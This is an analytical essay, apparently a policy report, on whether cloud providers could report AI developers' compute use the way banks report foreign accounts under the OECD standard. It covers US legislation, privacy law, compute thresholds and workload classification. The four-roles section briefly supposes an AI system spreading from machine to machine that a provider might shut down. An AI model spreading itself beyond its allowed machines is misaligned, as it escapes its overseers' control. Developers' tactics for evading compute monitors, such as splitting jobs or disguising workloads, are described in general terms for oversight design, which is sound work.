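# Cloud providers as reporters of compute use: where the comparison with banks fails

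## How banks report foreign accounts and what a compute report would copy

The Common Reporting Standard (CRS) is an international standard under which banks and other financial institutions report the accounts of foreigners to the local tax authority, which then sends the data to the state where each account holder is resident for tax. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted the standard in 2014, and the first states began exchanging data under it in 2017. Many states tax their residents on worldwide income, but their tax offices can't see accounts abroad unless someone there reports them. The CRS has the narrow purpose of getting them this information, which is sent every year without a request.

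Several proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) would give a similar job to cloud providers, the firms that rent out computing power remotely from their data centres. Developing an advanced AI system takes an enormous amount of computing power, or "compute", and many developers rent it instead of buying the machines. A cloud provider therefore sits between a developer and a government much as a bank sits between an account holder and a tax office. Banks are already reporting intermediaries, private firms that must report their customers' affairs to a government, and the law could give cloud providers the same role.

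In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues argue for using cloud providers as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators. They point to airlines, which check and record passengers for the state, and to banks, which under know-your-customer (KYC) rules must establish who their customers are and who owns or controls them. They add that far fewer firms can supply compute on the necessary scale than there are banks in the world. The Common Reporting Standard (CRS) goes further than KYC rules by requiring banks to report figures such as the account balance along with the customer's identity, and this information is then sent to another country.

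### One account, from opening to exchange

Suppose a woman who lives and pays tax in South Africa opens a savings account with a bank in Singapore. The bank must find out where she is resident for tax. It begins by asking her to sign a self-certification with her name, home address, date of birth, every jurisdiction in which she is resident for tax, and her taxpayer identification number (TIN) in each.

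According to the OECD's commentary on the amended rules, *International Standards for Automatic Exchange of Information in Tax Matters*, the bank must check the form against whatever else it holds, including the papers it collected under anti-money-laundering and KYC rules. If the two conflict, the bank needs either a new form or a reasonable explanation, with supporting documents where appropriate. In one of the OECD's examples, an account holder's address does not match the residence she declared, but the form stands because she is a diplomat and shows her diplomatic passport. The bank should normally have the form on the day the account opens, or within 90 days if that is impossible. A person who is resident in two countries must declare both, and the bank treats the account as reportable to each.

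Accounts opened before the rules came in need a different method, because their holders did not sign a form when opening them. The bank may rely on a documented home address, or else search its records for signs of a foreign link, such as a phone number abroad, a standing instruction to send money there, or a power of attorney held by someone who lives there. To stop people from avoiding reports by using shell companies, the bank must also identify the people who control any account-holding company that mainly earns passive income, such as dividends, and report those who are resident in a participating state.

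Once the year is over, the bank draws up its report. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on the Standard for Automatic Exchange* (2014) contains the original list of what goes into it:

- the account holder's name, address, jurisdiction or jurisdictions of residence and TIN, with the date and place of birth if the holder is an individual;
- the same details for each reportable person who controls the holder, if the holder is a company of the passive kind;
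- the account number;
- the name and identifying number of the financial institution;
- the balance or value of the account at the end of the year or, if the holder closed it during the year, the fact of closure;
- for a deposit account, the gross interest over the year;
- for a custodial account, in which an institution holds securities for someone, the gross interest, dividends and other income, and the gross proceeds from selling or redeeming the securities;
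- for any other account, the gross amount that the institution paid or credited to the holder.

The bank states the currency of each amount. The South African account holder's entry contains only her personal details, the account number, the bank's name, her balance in Singapore dollars on 31 December, and the year's interest. The balance is for that one day, so it would miss a large sum that she moved out in November. The interest covers the whole year, so it would reflect some of what the balance misses.

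Amendments to the CRS now also require the bank to state the type of account, whether it is new or pre-existing, whether it is joint and how many holders it has, whether the holder gave a valid self-certification, and in what role a controlling person controls a company. The amended rules first apply to the calendar year 2026, according to *IEIM400580*, a guidance page from HMRC, the British tax authority.

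The bank sends all this to Singapore's tax authority and has no dealings with South Africa's. Singapore's authority then forwards the entry to South Africa's in a standard file format. The OECD's model agreement gives it nine months from the end of the year to do so, so a balance on 31 December 2025 should arrive by the end of September 2026. South African officials can then compare it with the woman's tax return. If they have reason to think that the bank made a mistake or ignored the rules, they notify Singapore's authority, which must take whatever measures its own law allows. The South African officials must also keep the data confidential and use it only for the purposes the two sides agreed on. Either side can suspend the exchange if the other seriously fails in its duties.

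By 20 November 2025, tax authorities in 116 jurisdictions had begun exchanging data in this way, according to the OECD's *Peer Review of the Automatic Exchange of Financial Account Information 2025 Update* (2025). The United States, which exchanges data under its own law, is not among them. Another 13 jurisdictions have promised to start by 2028, according to the OECD's *International community meets in New Delhi to reflect on latest advances* (2025). Automatic exchange operates on a much larger scale than the older system, in which one tax authority asks another about particular taxpayers. In 2024 the participants automatically exchanged data on 171 million accounts, worth almost EUR 13 trillion, while requests under the older system covered at least 32,000 taxpayers.

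Reviewers have assessed how the system works in practice in 108 jurisdictions, rating 68 as on track, 19 as partially compliant and 21 as non-compliant. The non-compliant jurisdictions had fundamental deficiencies in their arrangements. The OECD credits the exchange of tax information and related measures with at least EUR 135 billion in additional revenue. That total includes money from voluntary disclosure programmes and offshore tax investigations, so the Common Reporting Standard (CRS) accounts for only part of it.

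### Four conditions that make it work

This chain depends on four facts about banking. Designers of a tax standard could take them for granted, but anyone applying the chain to another industry has to check whether each one holds there.

A bank already records the balance of a savings account because it couldn't run the account otherwise, and the customer would complain if the balance were wrong. The same holds for assets with no obvious price. Under the BVI International Tax Authority's *If the FI doesn't have the interest dividend distribution details*, which is guidance for institutions in the British Virgin Islands, an investment institution generally reports a holder's stake at the value it already calculates for its reports to that holder. Much of the identity checking also relies on existing records, since the bank collected most of the papers under KYC rules. The CRS adds a form and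 a yearly filing to these records.

Banks report a balance in one agreed unit, as an amount of money on a stated day. A tax official in Pretoria can convert a balance in Singapore dollars into rand at a published rate and add the result to a balance from a bank in Dublin. Two banks that hold identical deposits will report identical sums, whatever software they use and whatever the depositors plan to do with the money.

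The bank is a separate party from the account holder, and this separation is part of the OECD's definition of who must report. A custodial institution, for instance, must hold financial assets for the account of others and earn at least 20 per cent of its gross income from doing so. The woman in the example tells the bank where she lives, and she might lie, but the balance comes from the bank's books, which she cannot change. If she kept her savings as banknotes in a safe at home, there would be no institution to report them.

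The bank and the account holder belong to states whose authorities exchange data. Under the OECD's model agreement, an authority has to send data for a given year only if both jurisdictions have reporting laws in force for that year. In practice, the CRS works through pairs of jurisdictions, and some have many more partners than others. According to the OECD's *Exchanges of information under the AEOI Standard* (2026), Luxembourg sent data to 90 partners in 2025, Singapore to 86, and Armenia, which was in its first year, to 21. Exchanges can also stop. Russia sent data to 69 partners in 2021, and the OECD's table has no data for it in any later year. Curaçao has suspended its exchanges while it reviews how it protects confidential information.

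### Renting computing power to a stranger

Cloud providers sell computing power, which AI developers use to train and run models. A current AI model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers, called weights, together with a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training sets the weights. For a language model, the developer's software starts with random values, feeds in a stretch of text, and compares the model's guess at the next word with the actual next word. It then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. After trillions of words the model guesses well, and further training makes it useful. Running the finished model is called inference. The weights no longer change, but every answer takes computing power.

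Training and running AI models both consist almost entirely of multiplying and adding numbers. AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100, are chips built to do huge numbers of these operations at once. A data centre houses the accelerators and supplies them with electricity, cooling and fast connections to one another. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers trained and ran the most advanced models on thousands to tens of thousands of accelerators. The largest installations have grown considerably since then.

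The usual measure of how much computing a job took is its total number of FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer. There are two common ways to estimate the total for a training run. One starts from the model. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP for each weight and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text: two to make the guess and four to work out the correction. For a model with *N* weights and a text of *D* tokens:

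training FLOP ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Training a model with 300 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at roughly six FLOP per weight per token. Inference takes only about two FLOP per weight per token because it doesn't adjust the weights.

The other estimate starts from the machines:

training FLOP ≈ number of accelerators × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of an accelerator's peak speed that the job achieves. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training. Ten thousand of them running at 40 per cent utilisation for 80 days would perform about 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so the two estimates could easily describe the same job.

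Suppose a developer in one country rents those 10,000 accelerators from a provider in another. The provider runs the building, power supply, cooling and network. It also replaces failed chips, guards the site, and assigns machines to the customer. The developer connects over the internet, installs its own software, loads its own data and starts the training run. The industry calls this infrastructure as a service. The provider can send a correct bill if it knows which machines the customer had and for how long. Heim and colleagues observe that providers already store technical data on large AI jobs because they need it for billing, managing their equipment, and checking that they delivered the service they promised.

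In other kinds of cloud service, the provider may also supply much of the software on which the customer builds, or may run a finished model to which the customer only sends questions. A chatbot user is using accelerators in a data centre but has not rented them in the sense that matters here. Heim and colleagues exclude services that offer only ready-made models from their definition of a compute provider.

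Under a compute report modeled on the CRS, the provider would establish who the customer is and which state is entitled to information about it. It would record how much computing the customer used over some period and report the amount to an agency in the provider's own country, which would pass the report to the customer's home state. This duty goes beyond keeping records, and Heim and colleagues distinguish the two. They think that in many cases a provider should hold its records privately and release them only when existing law requires it, for example in answer to a warrant. That resembles the older system, in which states asked about particular taxpayers. Heim and colleagues add that regulators may want providers to report some activities unprompted, such as a large training run, which resembles the CRS.

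The table below pairs each element of the bank system with its nearest counterpart in computing. "Doubtful" means the counterpart is missing or unclear in at least some important cases.

| CRS element | In the example | Nearest compute counterpart | Is the match good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institution | The bank in Singapore | The cloud provider | Doubtful where a developer runs its own data centres |
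| Account | The savings account | The customer's account with the provider | Good |
| Holder | The depositor | The customer that rents the accelerators | Doubtful where the customer is a reseller |
| Balance | Singapore dollars on 31 December | FLOP over a period | Doubtful both as a unit and as a figure that the provider already has |
| Local authority | Singapore's tax authority | An agency in the state where the data centre stands | Doubtful where the state has no such agency |
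| Home state | South Africa | The state where the developer has its base, or from which its owners control it | Doubtful without an agreed test like tax residence |

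## Four positions on making cloud providers report

People who have written about whether governments should demand compute reports fall roughly into four camps. Some researchers think cloud providers would make good reporting intermediaries. Lawyers who study privacy worry about what a government could force a provider to reveal. Other critics don't object to reporting but think the amount of computing is a poor reason to single out a customer. The fourth camp, mostly people who study how rival states could check on each other, would rather control the chips and data centres than the service that rents them out.

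### The provider as a checkpoint

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China, but did not restrict renting them. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, pointed out that a Chinese company could still use the same chips through a cloud service, and that American providers had no duty to verify who their customers were. They proposed a scheme modelled on banking rules. A provider would identify customers who use computing above a set threshold, keep records, watch for fraud, and report any customer that fits a "high-risk" profile written by the government. This is narrower than the CRS, under which a bank reports a foreigner's account whether or not it looks suspicious.

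Congress was then considering a bill to ban Chinese remote use of the chips altogether. Egan and Heim opposed a ban because it would reduce American providers' market share and push China to build up its own computing industry. They preferred to leave access open and monitor it. A provider can cut off rented computing at any time, but an exporter can't recall a chip once it leaves the country, and the buyer can combine it with others into a large cluster. The provider also knows how much computing each customer is using, so a government could permit small uses and stop large ones.

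Heim and colleagues later widened the proposal to four roles. As a securer, a provider protects its customers' models from theft, much as data centres that hold American health or defence data must already meet legal security standards. As a record keeper, it stores general information about who used how much computing, which a government could use to follow national trends, connect an account with a real company, or trace the people responsible after an incident. As a verifier, it checks who the customer is and whether the job is what the customer claims, for instance whether a developer has given the government any required notice of a large training run. As an enforcer, it limits or cuts off access. It might refuse to host an unlicensed model or shut down an AI system that spreads from machine to machine.

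Reporting is a separate duty from these four roles. The CRS requires banks to report, but not to punish anyone for owing tax. A government could likewise adopt the reporting part of the proposal without the enforcement, and someone who dislikes Amazon or Microsoft policing AI could still support reporting.

The case for giving these jobs to cloud providers is that there are few of them and their customers use very different amounts of compute. Large data centres are so expensive that a small number of companies own most of the capacity, and each typically serves several AI developers, so one set of rules for providers reaches many developers. Providers can then identify the customers of interest by how much compute they use. Egan and Heim would set the threshold in total operations, because providers can calculate these from the chip-hours they already bill for. A university group that rents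 eight accelerators for a weekend would fall far below it. Heim and colleagues have in mind computing jobs that cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

That filter also helps them answer privacy objections. Most customers above the threshold would be companies, and laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation protect information about individuals more strictly than information about firms. Tax reporting has no comparable filter, because banks must report new individual accounts however small the balance. A scheme for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) might cover a few dozen customers, while the CRS covers 171 million accounts.

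Heim and colleagues acknowledge that several of the largest providers develop AI themselves or have close partnerships with developers, which weakens this picture. At the time of writing, Microsoft had such a partnership with OpenAI, as Amazon and Google did with Anthropic. Heim and colleagues insist that a company should not escape the rules by labelling its use of its own machines as internal. That closes a loophole, but it means the provider would be reporting on itself.

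### American attempts to turn the idea into law

The United States has tried several times to regulate cloud providers in this way. In January 2021, Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Secretary of Commerce to propose know-your-customer (KYC) rules for infrastructure-as-a-service providers, to keep foreign hackers off American servers. Joe Biden extended the idea to AI in Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023. According to the law-journal article *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), providers were to alert the government when foreign customers used their services to train models with potential for malicious use, if the training exceeded a compute threshold that the Secretary would set.

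On 29 January 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to carry out both orders. A provider that knew of such a training run would have had to report it, along with the customer's name, address, means and source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses. The rule concerned large general-purpose models that could help with "malicious cyber-enabled activity". The rule's examples of such activity included tricking people into giving up access, flooding a website with traffic until it fails, and generating misinformation.

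A bank's compliance staff would recognize much of that list, but not the trigger for reporting. A bank reports an account because of where the holder is resident, which is recorded on a form. Under the proposed rule, someone had to judge whether a model still in training might later be useful to hackers. Lu observes that the department left open how to make that judgement and reserved the authority to the Secretary.

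Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. The 2021 order remained in force, so the identity checks kept some legal basis, but the rule seems never to have taken effect. Lu still called it a draft in autumn 2025, and the bills that followed in 2026 were meant to create identity checks and reports that a final rule would already have covered.

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill from April 2025, would use export law instead. The Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing capacity over a network fell outside its export regulations, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The bill would add "remote access" to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, alongside exports. The full text, in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026),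 covers a foreign person who uses a controlled item over a network from a different location, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. In the debate, Representative Baumgartner of Washington gave the example of a Chinese firm wanting to rent a cluster of advanced chips in an overseas data centre. Under the bill, the Commerce Department could require a licence first.

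The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, and the Senate referred it to its Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs. PolicySoup's bill tracker, *Remote Access Security Act*, lists it as in committee. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule that partly overlaps with the bill. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China and some other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

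A licensing law gives a provider a strong reason to find out who its customers are, especially as the bill's definition includes access given negligently. But it does not by itself produce anything like a bank's annual report.

Representative Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey has worked on reporting more directly. A draft bill bearing his name and dated 11 January 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), would require American infrastructure providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. If an entity associated with a "specified foreign entity", a term defined in the Internal Revenue Code, was using the service, the provider would have to pass the verification to the intelligence agencies and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The Commerce Department would bar any such customer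 that it found using the service for malicious cyber activity, and would tell Congress every year for five years what percentage of customers were specified foreign entities.

The Cloud Security Act, which Gottheimer introduced with Representative John Moolenaar of Michigan on 26 June 2026, asks for much less. Current law generally prohibits cloud companies from giving the government their customers' content or records, according to the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026). A company that suspects a foreign adversary of misusing its machines therefore takes a legal risk if it tells the government. The bill would let providers voluntarily report such suspicions to the Commerce Department. Its two sponsors describe it differently. In the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation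 To Close Loophole* (2026), Moolenaar says the bill will "require" cloud platforms to verify their users' identity, which is hard to reconcile with voluntary reporting.

A bank can tell an unhappy depositor that the law requires it to report, but a cloud provider that is only permitted to report has to weigh its suspicion against the risk of losing a paying customer to a competitor that asks fewer questions. Permitting providers to report removes a legal obstacle, but it can't give a government complete figures.

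These measures also send the information in the opposite direction from the CRS. The bank in Singapore reports its South African depositor so that South Africa can tax her. An American provider would report a Chinese customer so that the United States could decide what to do about it, and China would receive nothing. Egan and Heim want other countries to adopt matching rules. Heim and colleagues think their scheme depends on many countries joining, since AI work could otherwise move to places with weaker oversight, but they acknowledge that they do not work out the international side in detail. So far the American proposals resemble a bank's suspicious-transaction reports to its own government more than an exchange between tax authorities.

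### Privacy and compelled speech

In her article, Lu warns about compute monitoring but would permit a good deal of it. She separates the records a provider keeps about its own business from the data and models customers store on its machines, and she thinks the US Constitution treats the two very differently.

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches. Courts ask whether a person expected privacy and whether that expectation was reasonable. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose this protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to the numbers a telephone customer dials, which the phone company logs for its own purposes, in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). Lu expects courts to treat usage logs and records of compute purchases the same way, so on this point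 American law would probably treat a cloud customer much like a bank depositor.

The First Amendment protects people from being forced to speak as well as from being silenced, and companies have used it to challenge disclosure laws. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts have been lenient about required commercial disclosures that are purely factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome. Lu thinks a requirement to report when a training run took place and how much computing it used would pass easily. A requirement to report whether the model might help hackers could fail, because that is a judgement and the provider might well be wrong. The 2024 proposal had this problem. Lu argues that its reference to capabilities reached beyond usage figures to the customer's model and training data.

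Customers can keep that material from the provider. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all let them encrypt stored data with keys the provider does not hold. The three companies also sell confidential computing, in which special hardware shields data even while a program is working on it, so that the provider's staff can't read it. Lu argues that customers who take such steps have a reasonable expectation of privacy, and that the third-party doctrine should not remove it.

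The courts have not settled this. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption resembles translation into another language, and that the Fourth Amendment has never protected a text merely because it is hard to read. Kerr's critics reply that encryption is closer to a lock, because anyone can learn a language but nobody can guess a good key. Lu agrees with the critics and points to later Supreme Court decisions. In *Riley v. California* (2014) the Court required a warrant to search an arrested person's phone, because phones hold so much private material. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) it declined to treat a phone's location records as truly volunteered by its owner.

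The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, so a provider may look through its customers' files for its own reasons without violating it. But if it does so mainly to help the government, courts may treat it as the government's agent. The closest precedents concern images of child sexual abuse, which American platforms must report if they find them but have no federal duty to look for. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that Google had not acted as a government agent when it scanned for such images, since no statute compelled the scanning. Lu argues that a duty to report training runs the provider already knows about would be safe for the same reason, and she reads the 2024 proposal as such a duty. A duty to search for dangerous models would be much riskier. There is no public sign that the leading providers inspect the models their customers train, so a provider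 that started doing so after a new law could hardly claim to be acting for its own reasons.

Banks must search under the CRS, but only through their own files. Searching a customer's training data would be more like opening a safe-deposit box. Providers also couldn't rely on their terms of service to establish the customer's consent, because courts disagree about whether users give up Fourth Amendment protection by accepting such terms. Lu adds that the three big providers' terms leave customers in control of their data and contain no notice that anyone will monitor it for the police.

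The article's most ambitious argument is about orders to build a way around encryption. In 2016 the FBI demanded that Apple write software to get past the security of a gunman's iPhone, then found another way in before the courts resolved the dispute. American courts have accepted that encryption code can be speech, because programmers use it to express ideas. Lu argues that a cloud provider's code also expresses the company's public commitment to privacy, so an order to write a backdoor would force the company to contradict itself. The government would then have to show that the order was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Lu expects a general backdoor to fail that test, since it would expose a mass of innocent data for the sake of a few dangerous models, and the makers of those models could get around it by adding their own encryption.

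Other scholars reply that code which only makes a machine do something isn't speech. Courts have recognised that distinction but haven't drawn a clear line, so a provider could not count on winning. Precedent supports Lu's view of usage figures more firmly than her view of backdoors.

The Fourth Amendment may also protect the foreign customers that the American measures target less than Lu's argument suggests. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the amendment did not apply when American agents searched a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. It is less clear how far it protects a foreign company's data on a server in Virginia. The First Amendment claim avoids this problem because it belongs to the provider.

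Lu thinks lawmakers should ask only for objectively defined usage figures and transaction data. A report modelled on the CRS would contain little else, so she objects mainly to schemes that go further. She accepts that the figures that are easiest to collect without intruding on anyone may also be the least useful for detecting danger.

### Whether the amount of computing is the right trigger

Critics of compute thresholds start from that last problem. A threshold works if large jobs are dangerous and small ones aren't, but the computing needed for any particular ability keeps falling as developers find better methods. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that between 2012 and 2023 the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with an uncertainty range of roughly five to fourteen months.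 At the central estimate, after *t* months:

computing needed = original amount × 2^(−*t*/8)

After two years the same performance takes an eighth of the computing, and after four years a sixty-fourth. A developer that once needed 10,000 accelerators for 80 days would need about 160 for the same period after four years, even if the chips had not improved. A fixed threshold would catch the first company to reach a dangerous ability but miss the many that reached it later with less computing.

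In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argues more broadly that the relationship between computing and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, so writing a threshold into law assumes more foresight than anyone has. Small models have repeatedly outperformed much larger ones. Developers can also improve a finished model in ways that add little or nothing to its training total, for example by letting it use more computing for each answer. Egan and Heim's scheme would not record that computing, because they address how models are developed and leave how they are used to later work. Lu mentions an attack that needs even less computing and that no measure of computing would reveal, in which someone plants a small malicious change in existing software.

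Defenders of thresholds concede much of this. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue that training compute should serve as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, but should not by itself determine what safety measures a developer must take. Compute is a practical filter because a developer can estimate it before training begins, an outsider can check it, and larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. Heim and colleagues would similarly let regulators combine scale with other criteria. Egan and Heim want the government to reassess the threshold periodically as training becomes more efficient.

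Regular reassessment would be difficult. At the pace Ho and colleagues estimated, a government would have to halve the threshold every eight months to keep catching AI models of the same ability. Each cut would bring in more customers using that much computing for something harmless, making it harder to keep the promise to leave ordinary customers alone. Tax offices don't face this difficulty, because a $10,000 deposit doesn't become more important every year.

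The filter works better if its purpose is early warning. New abilities tend to appear first in the largest models, and a high threshold will keep identifying the companies that train them. It will not identify everyone who can build a model as good as the best one from four years ago. A government that wants a list of those developers needs another source of information, and cloud providers probably could not supply it from their usage records.

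### Controlling the chip or the site

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) start with the problem of how states could check that other states are keeping an agreement on AI. This is harder than a regulator checking a company in its own country, because the states might be military rivals and each would suspect the others of cheating.

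A chain of reports is weak evidence when a government in the chain has a reason to lie. Singapore's tax authority has little reason to falsify a South African depositor's balance before forwarding it. A government secretly training a powerful model would have a strong reason to send a false report, and the companies in its territory would probably cooperate. Its rivals would want evidence that did not depend on the government or the companies being honest. They could get it more readily from the physical equipment, through features of the chips, devices attached to them, or inspections of the data centre.

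Hardware has some advantages as a target for regulation. Heim and colleagues themselves list three: outsiders can detect large collections of chips, sellers can deny them to particular buyers, and both can count them. A rule about chips or sites also applies to a company or an army that owns its machines and doesn't rent them out. Export controls already rely on sellers' control over supply. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, has proposed going further by selling the best American chips only to buyers who accept minimum standards for AI.

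Egan and Heim, however, complain that chip controls are blunt, since nobody can take back a chip or govern its use after the sale. Features in the chip itself might address part of that complaint, but Lu is interested in them because a chip that measured how much computing its owner had done, and where, could give the regulator a figure without letting anyone read the data. That would avoid the fight over backdoors. Baker and colleagues warn that many of the necessary technologies do not exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them. Cloud providers already bill customers for the computing they use.

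The two approaches are compatible, and Lennart Heim has co-authored work on both. Provider reports suit a government that has legal power over the provider and wants to know what the provider's customers are doing. Checks on chips and sites are for cases where no such power exists, or where the state that has it can't be trusted to use it.

### The facts on which they disagree

Part of this dispute is about how much surveillance people should accept, which better information will not settle. The rest depends on how data centres, their customers and the surrounding states behave.

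The privacy argument and the case for provider reports both depend on what a provider can see. If it can recognise a large training run from records it already keeps, a useful report need not involve anything Lu wants to protect. If it can't, regulators will have to accept vague reports or ask for access to the customer's data.

Egan and Heim assume that a provider can convert chip-hours into a total number of operations. For that total to work like a bank balance, two providers would have to get the same number for the same job, and the number would have to be related to what the regulator cares about. Critics of thresholds doubt that even an accurate count meets the second condition.

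A customer can also divide a job among several providers or accounts so that no part reaches the threshold. Lu calls this "structuring", a term banks use for keeping deposits small to avoid a report. It is less likely to work if someone can match the accounts and add up the pieces, or if splitting the work makes it much less efficient for the developer.

Better reporting by cloud providers would not help with advanced AI work that developers and governments run in their own data centres, because there is no provider to report it. The argument for checks on chips and sites gets stronger as the share of such work grows.

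Havens raise a similar difficulty for states. Provider reports need enough countries to join that developers have nowhere convenient to go, while chip controls need the countries that make the chips to agree on who may have them. Which is more realistic depends partly on whether a data centre in a haven answers to any regulator, either there or in its owner's home country.

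## What a cloud provider can see of a customer's work

The bank in Singapore records its South African depositor's balance in its own books, and that balance is what the tax office wants to know. A cloud provider has no comparable record showing that a customer trained a large AI model. It knows which machines it rented out, for how long, and perhaps how hard they ran, and it has to infer from this what the customer was doing.

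### Five layers of records

Heim and colleagues divide what a provider might know about a customer into five layers. They drew on conversations with providers and on the privacy policies of companies ranging from Amazon and Google to small specialists.

Providers already collect identifying information about their customers, including names, billing addresses, card details, IP addresses, connection times, and device language settings. These records show who is paying and roughly where the users are. They resemble a bank's customer file, but customers can fake much of the information. Heim and colleagues think stricter checks are feasible for the few customers who rent enough computing to matter. They suggest using the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a company's real owners.

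Billing records show what hardware the customer rented and for how many hours. Every provider has them, and a customer would find them very hard or impossible to alter. They are the closest thing a provider has to a bank balance, but they establish only an upper limit on how much computation the customer did. Ten thousand H100s rented for 80 days are enough to train the model with 300 billion weights described earlier, but the bill would be the same if the customer used them to run a popular chatbot or several thousand small experiments, or left them idle.

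Providers monitor their clusters, which are groups of linked computers that can work on one job. They record how much power the computers draw and how much data passes between them, mainly to keep the equipment working. These readings show whether the machines were busy and whether they were working together. If thousands of accelerators keep exchanging data in a regular rhythm, they are probably working on the same job. A customer can change the pattern by changing its software, but the job will probably run less efficiently.

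More detailed readings come from inside each computer, or node, which may hold several accelerators. They include how much of an accelerator is active and how quickly data moves in and out of its memory. Existing tools can collect these readings, and some providers use them, though others may not. A provider may have trouble getting the readings if the customer controls all the software on the machine. Heim and colleagues warn that analysing some of them could reveal details of the customer's data, even if nobody opens a file.

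The innermost layer is the customer's code, data and training settings. Anyone who can read the code can see whether it adjusts a model's weights, which would show that the customer is training a model. Providers don't collect this information, and they design their services so that they ordinarily cannot inspect or keep what a customer runs. They also promise in their terms of service not to look without permission unless they must to keep the cluster working or to obey the law, and they typically audit their own employees' access to customer data. Heim and colleagues regard giving providers direct access to code and data as unacceptable, and Lu's legal analysis suggests that the US government would have trouble demanding it.

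*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to monitor AI computing, likewise concludes that providers' existing records cover the core indicators a regulator would need. That is true for how much hardware a customer had, but someone has to interpret the records to determine what the hardware was used for.

### Working out what kind of job is running

Heim and colleagues call this interpretation workload classification. A classifier sorts jobs into categories using signs visible from outside, without reading the customer's code or data. The broadest division is between AI and other work that uses accelerators, such as graphics and scientific simulations. Within AI, a regulator may want to separate four stages: trying out designs, training a model, refining it with a smaller dataset, and running it for users.

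These stages leave different traces. In a typical large training run, the software divides each batch of text among thousands of accelerators. Each one calculates how the weights should change, and the accelerators then combine their results before starting the next batch. The network therefore carries regular bursts of traffic, the accelerators stay fairly steadily busy for weeks, and little data goes to or from the internet. A chatbot service constantly exchanges data with its users, and its load rises and falls with the number of people asking questions.

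Heim and colleagues sketch how a provider could use such differences:

1. The provider lists the hardware configurations it offers that could train a frontier model at a reasonable cost and speed. The list may be short, because providers tend to specialise in a few types of equipment.
2. It runs or simulates known jobs on each configuration, records the cluster and node readings, and labels each set of readings with the kind of job that produced it.
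3. It uses the labelled examples to set rules. These may be simple cut-offs, or a machine-learning program may find the patterns that separate one kind of job from another.
4. When a customer asks for one of the listed configurations, the provider checks the customer's identity and asks it to declare what it will use the machines for.
5. While the job is running, the classifier checks the readings against the declaration. If they conflict, or if the classifier is unsure, the provider investigates further.

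The customer's declaration is much like the self-certification that a bank depositor signs. A bank can check the depositor's statement against identity papers, but a cloud provider can check the customer's only against readings of power and traffic.

Collecting the examples may be the hardest step. Few companies have trained a frontier model, and simulating such a run on thousands of accelerators would be expensive. The examples also go out of date, a problem banks don't have in recognizing deposits. Developers keep changing how they design their models and divide work among chips, and Heim and colleagues say that providers would have to update their methods to keep up.

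In early work, researchers used records of more than 3,000 jobs from a computing centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to build classifiers that told ten designs of AI model apart with 95 per cent accuracy. Others reached similar accuracy on different kinds of high-performance computing, sometimes from power draw alone. Heim and colleagues doubted that such classifiers would be as accurate in a commercial data centre. The researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on a few types of hardware, and probably with more uniform software than real customers use. Even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

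The researchers' tests also did not include customers who were trying to hide their work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested how well classifiers work against deliberate evasion.

### A test on 1,404 runs

Two months later, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) reported such a test in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They ran 162 distinct workloads by their count, although the numbers in their table add up to 149. Of the 1,404 runs, 867 trained a model, 352 ran a trained one, and 185 had nothing to do with AI. This last group included physics simulations, video processing, cryptocurrency mining and idle chips. The tests covered nine types of Nvidia chip, from a laptop graphics card to the B200, a data-centre accelerator.

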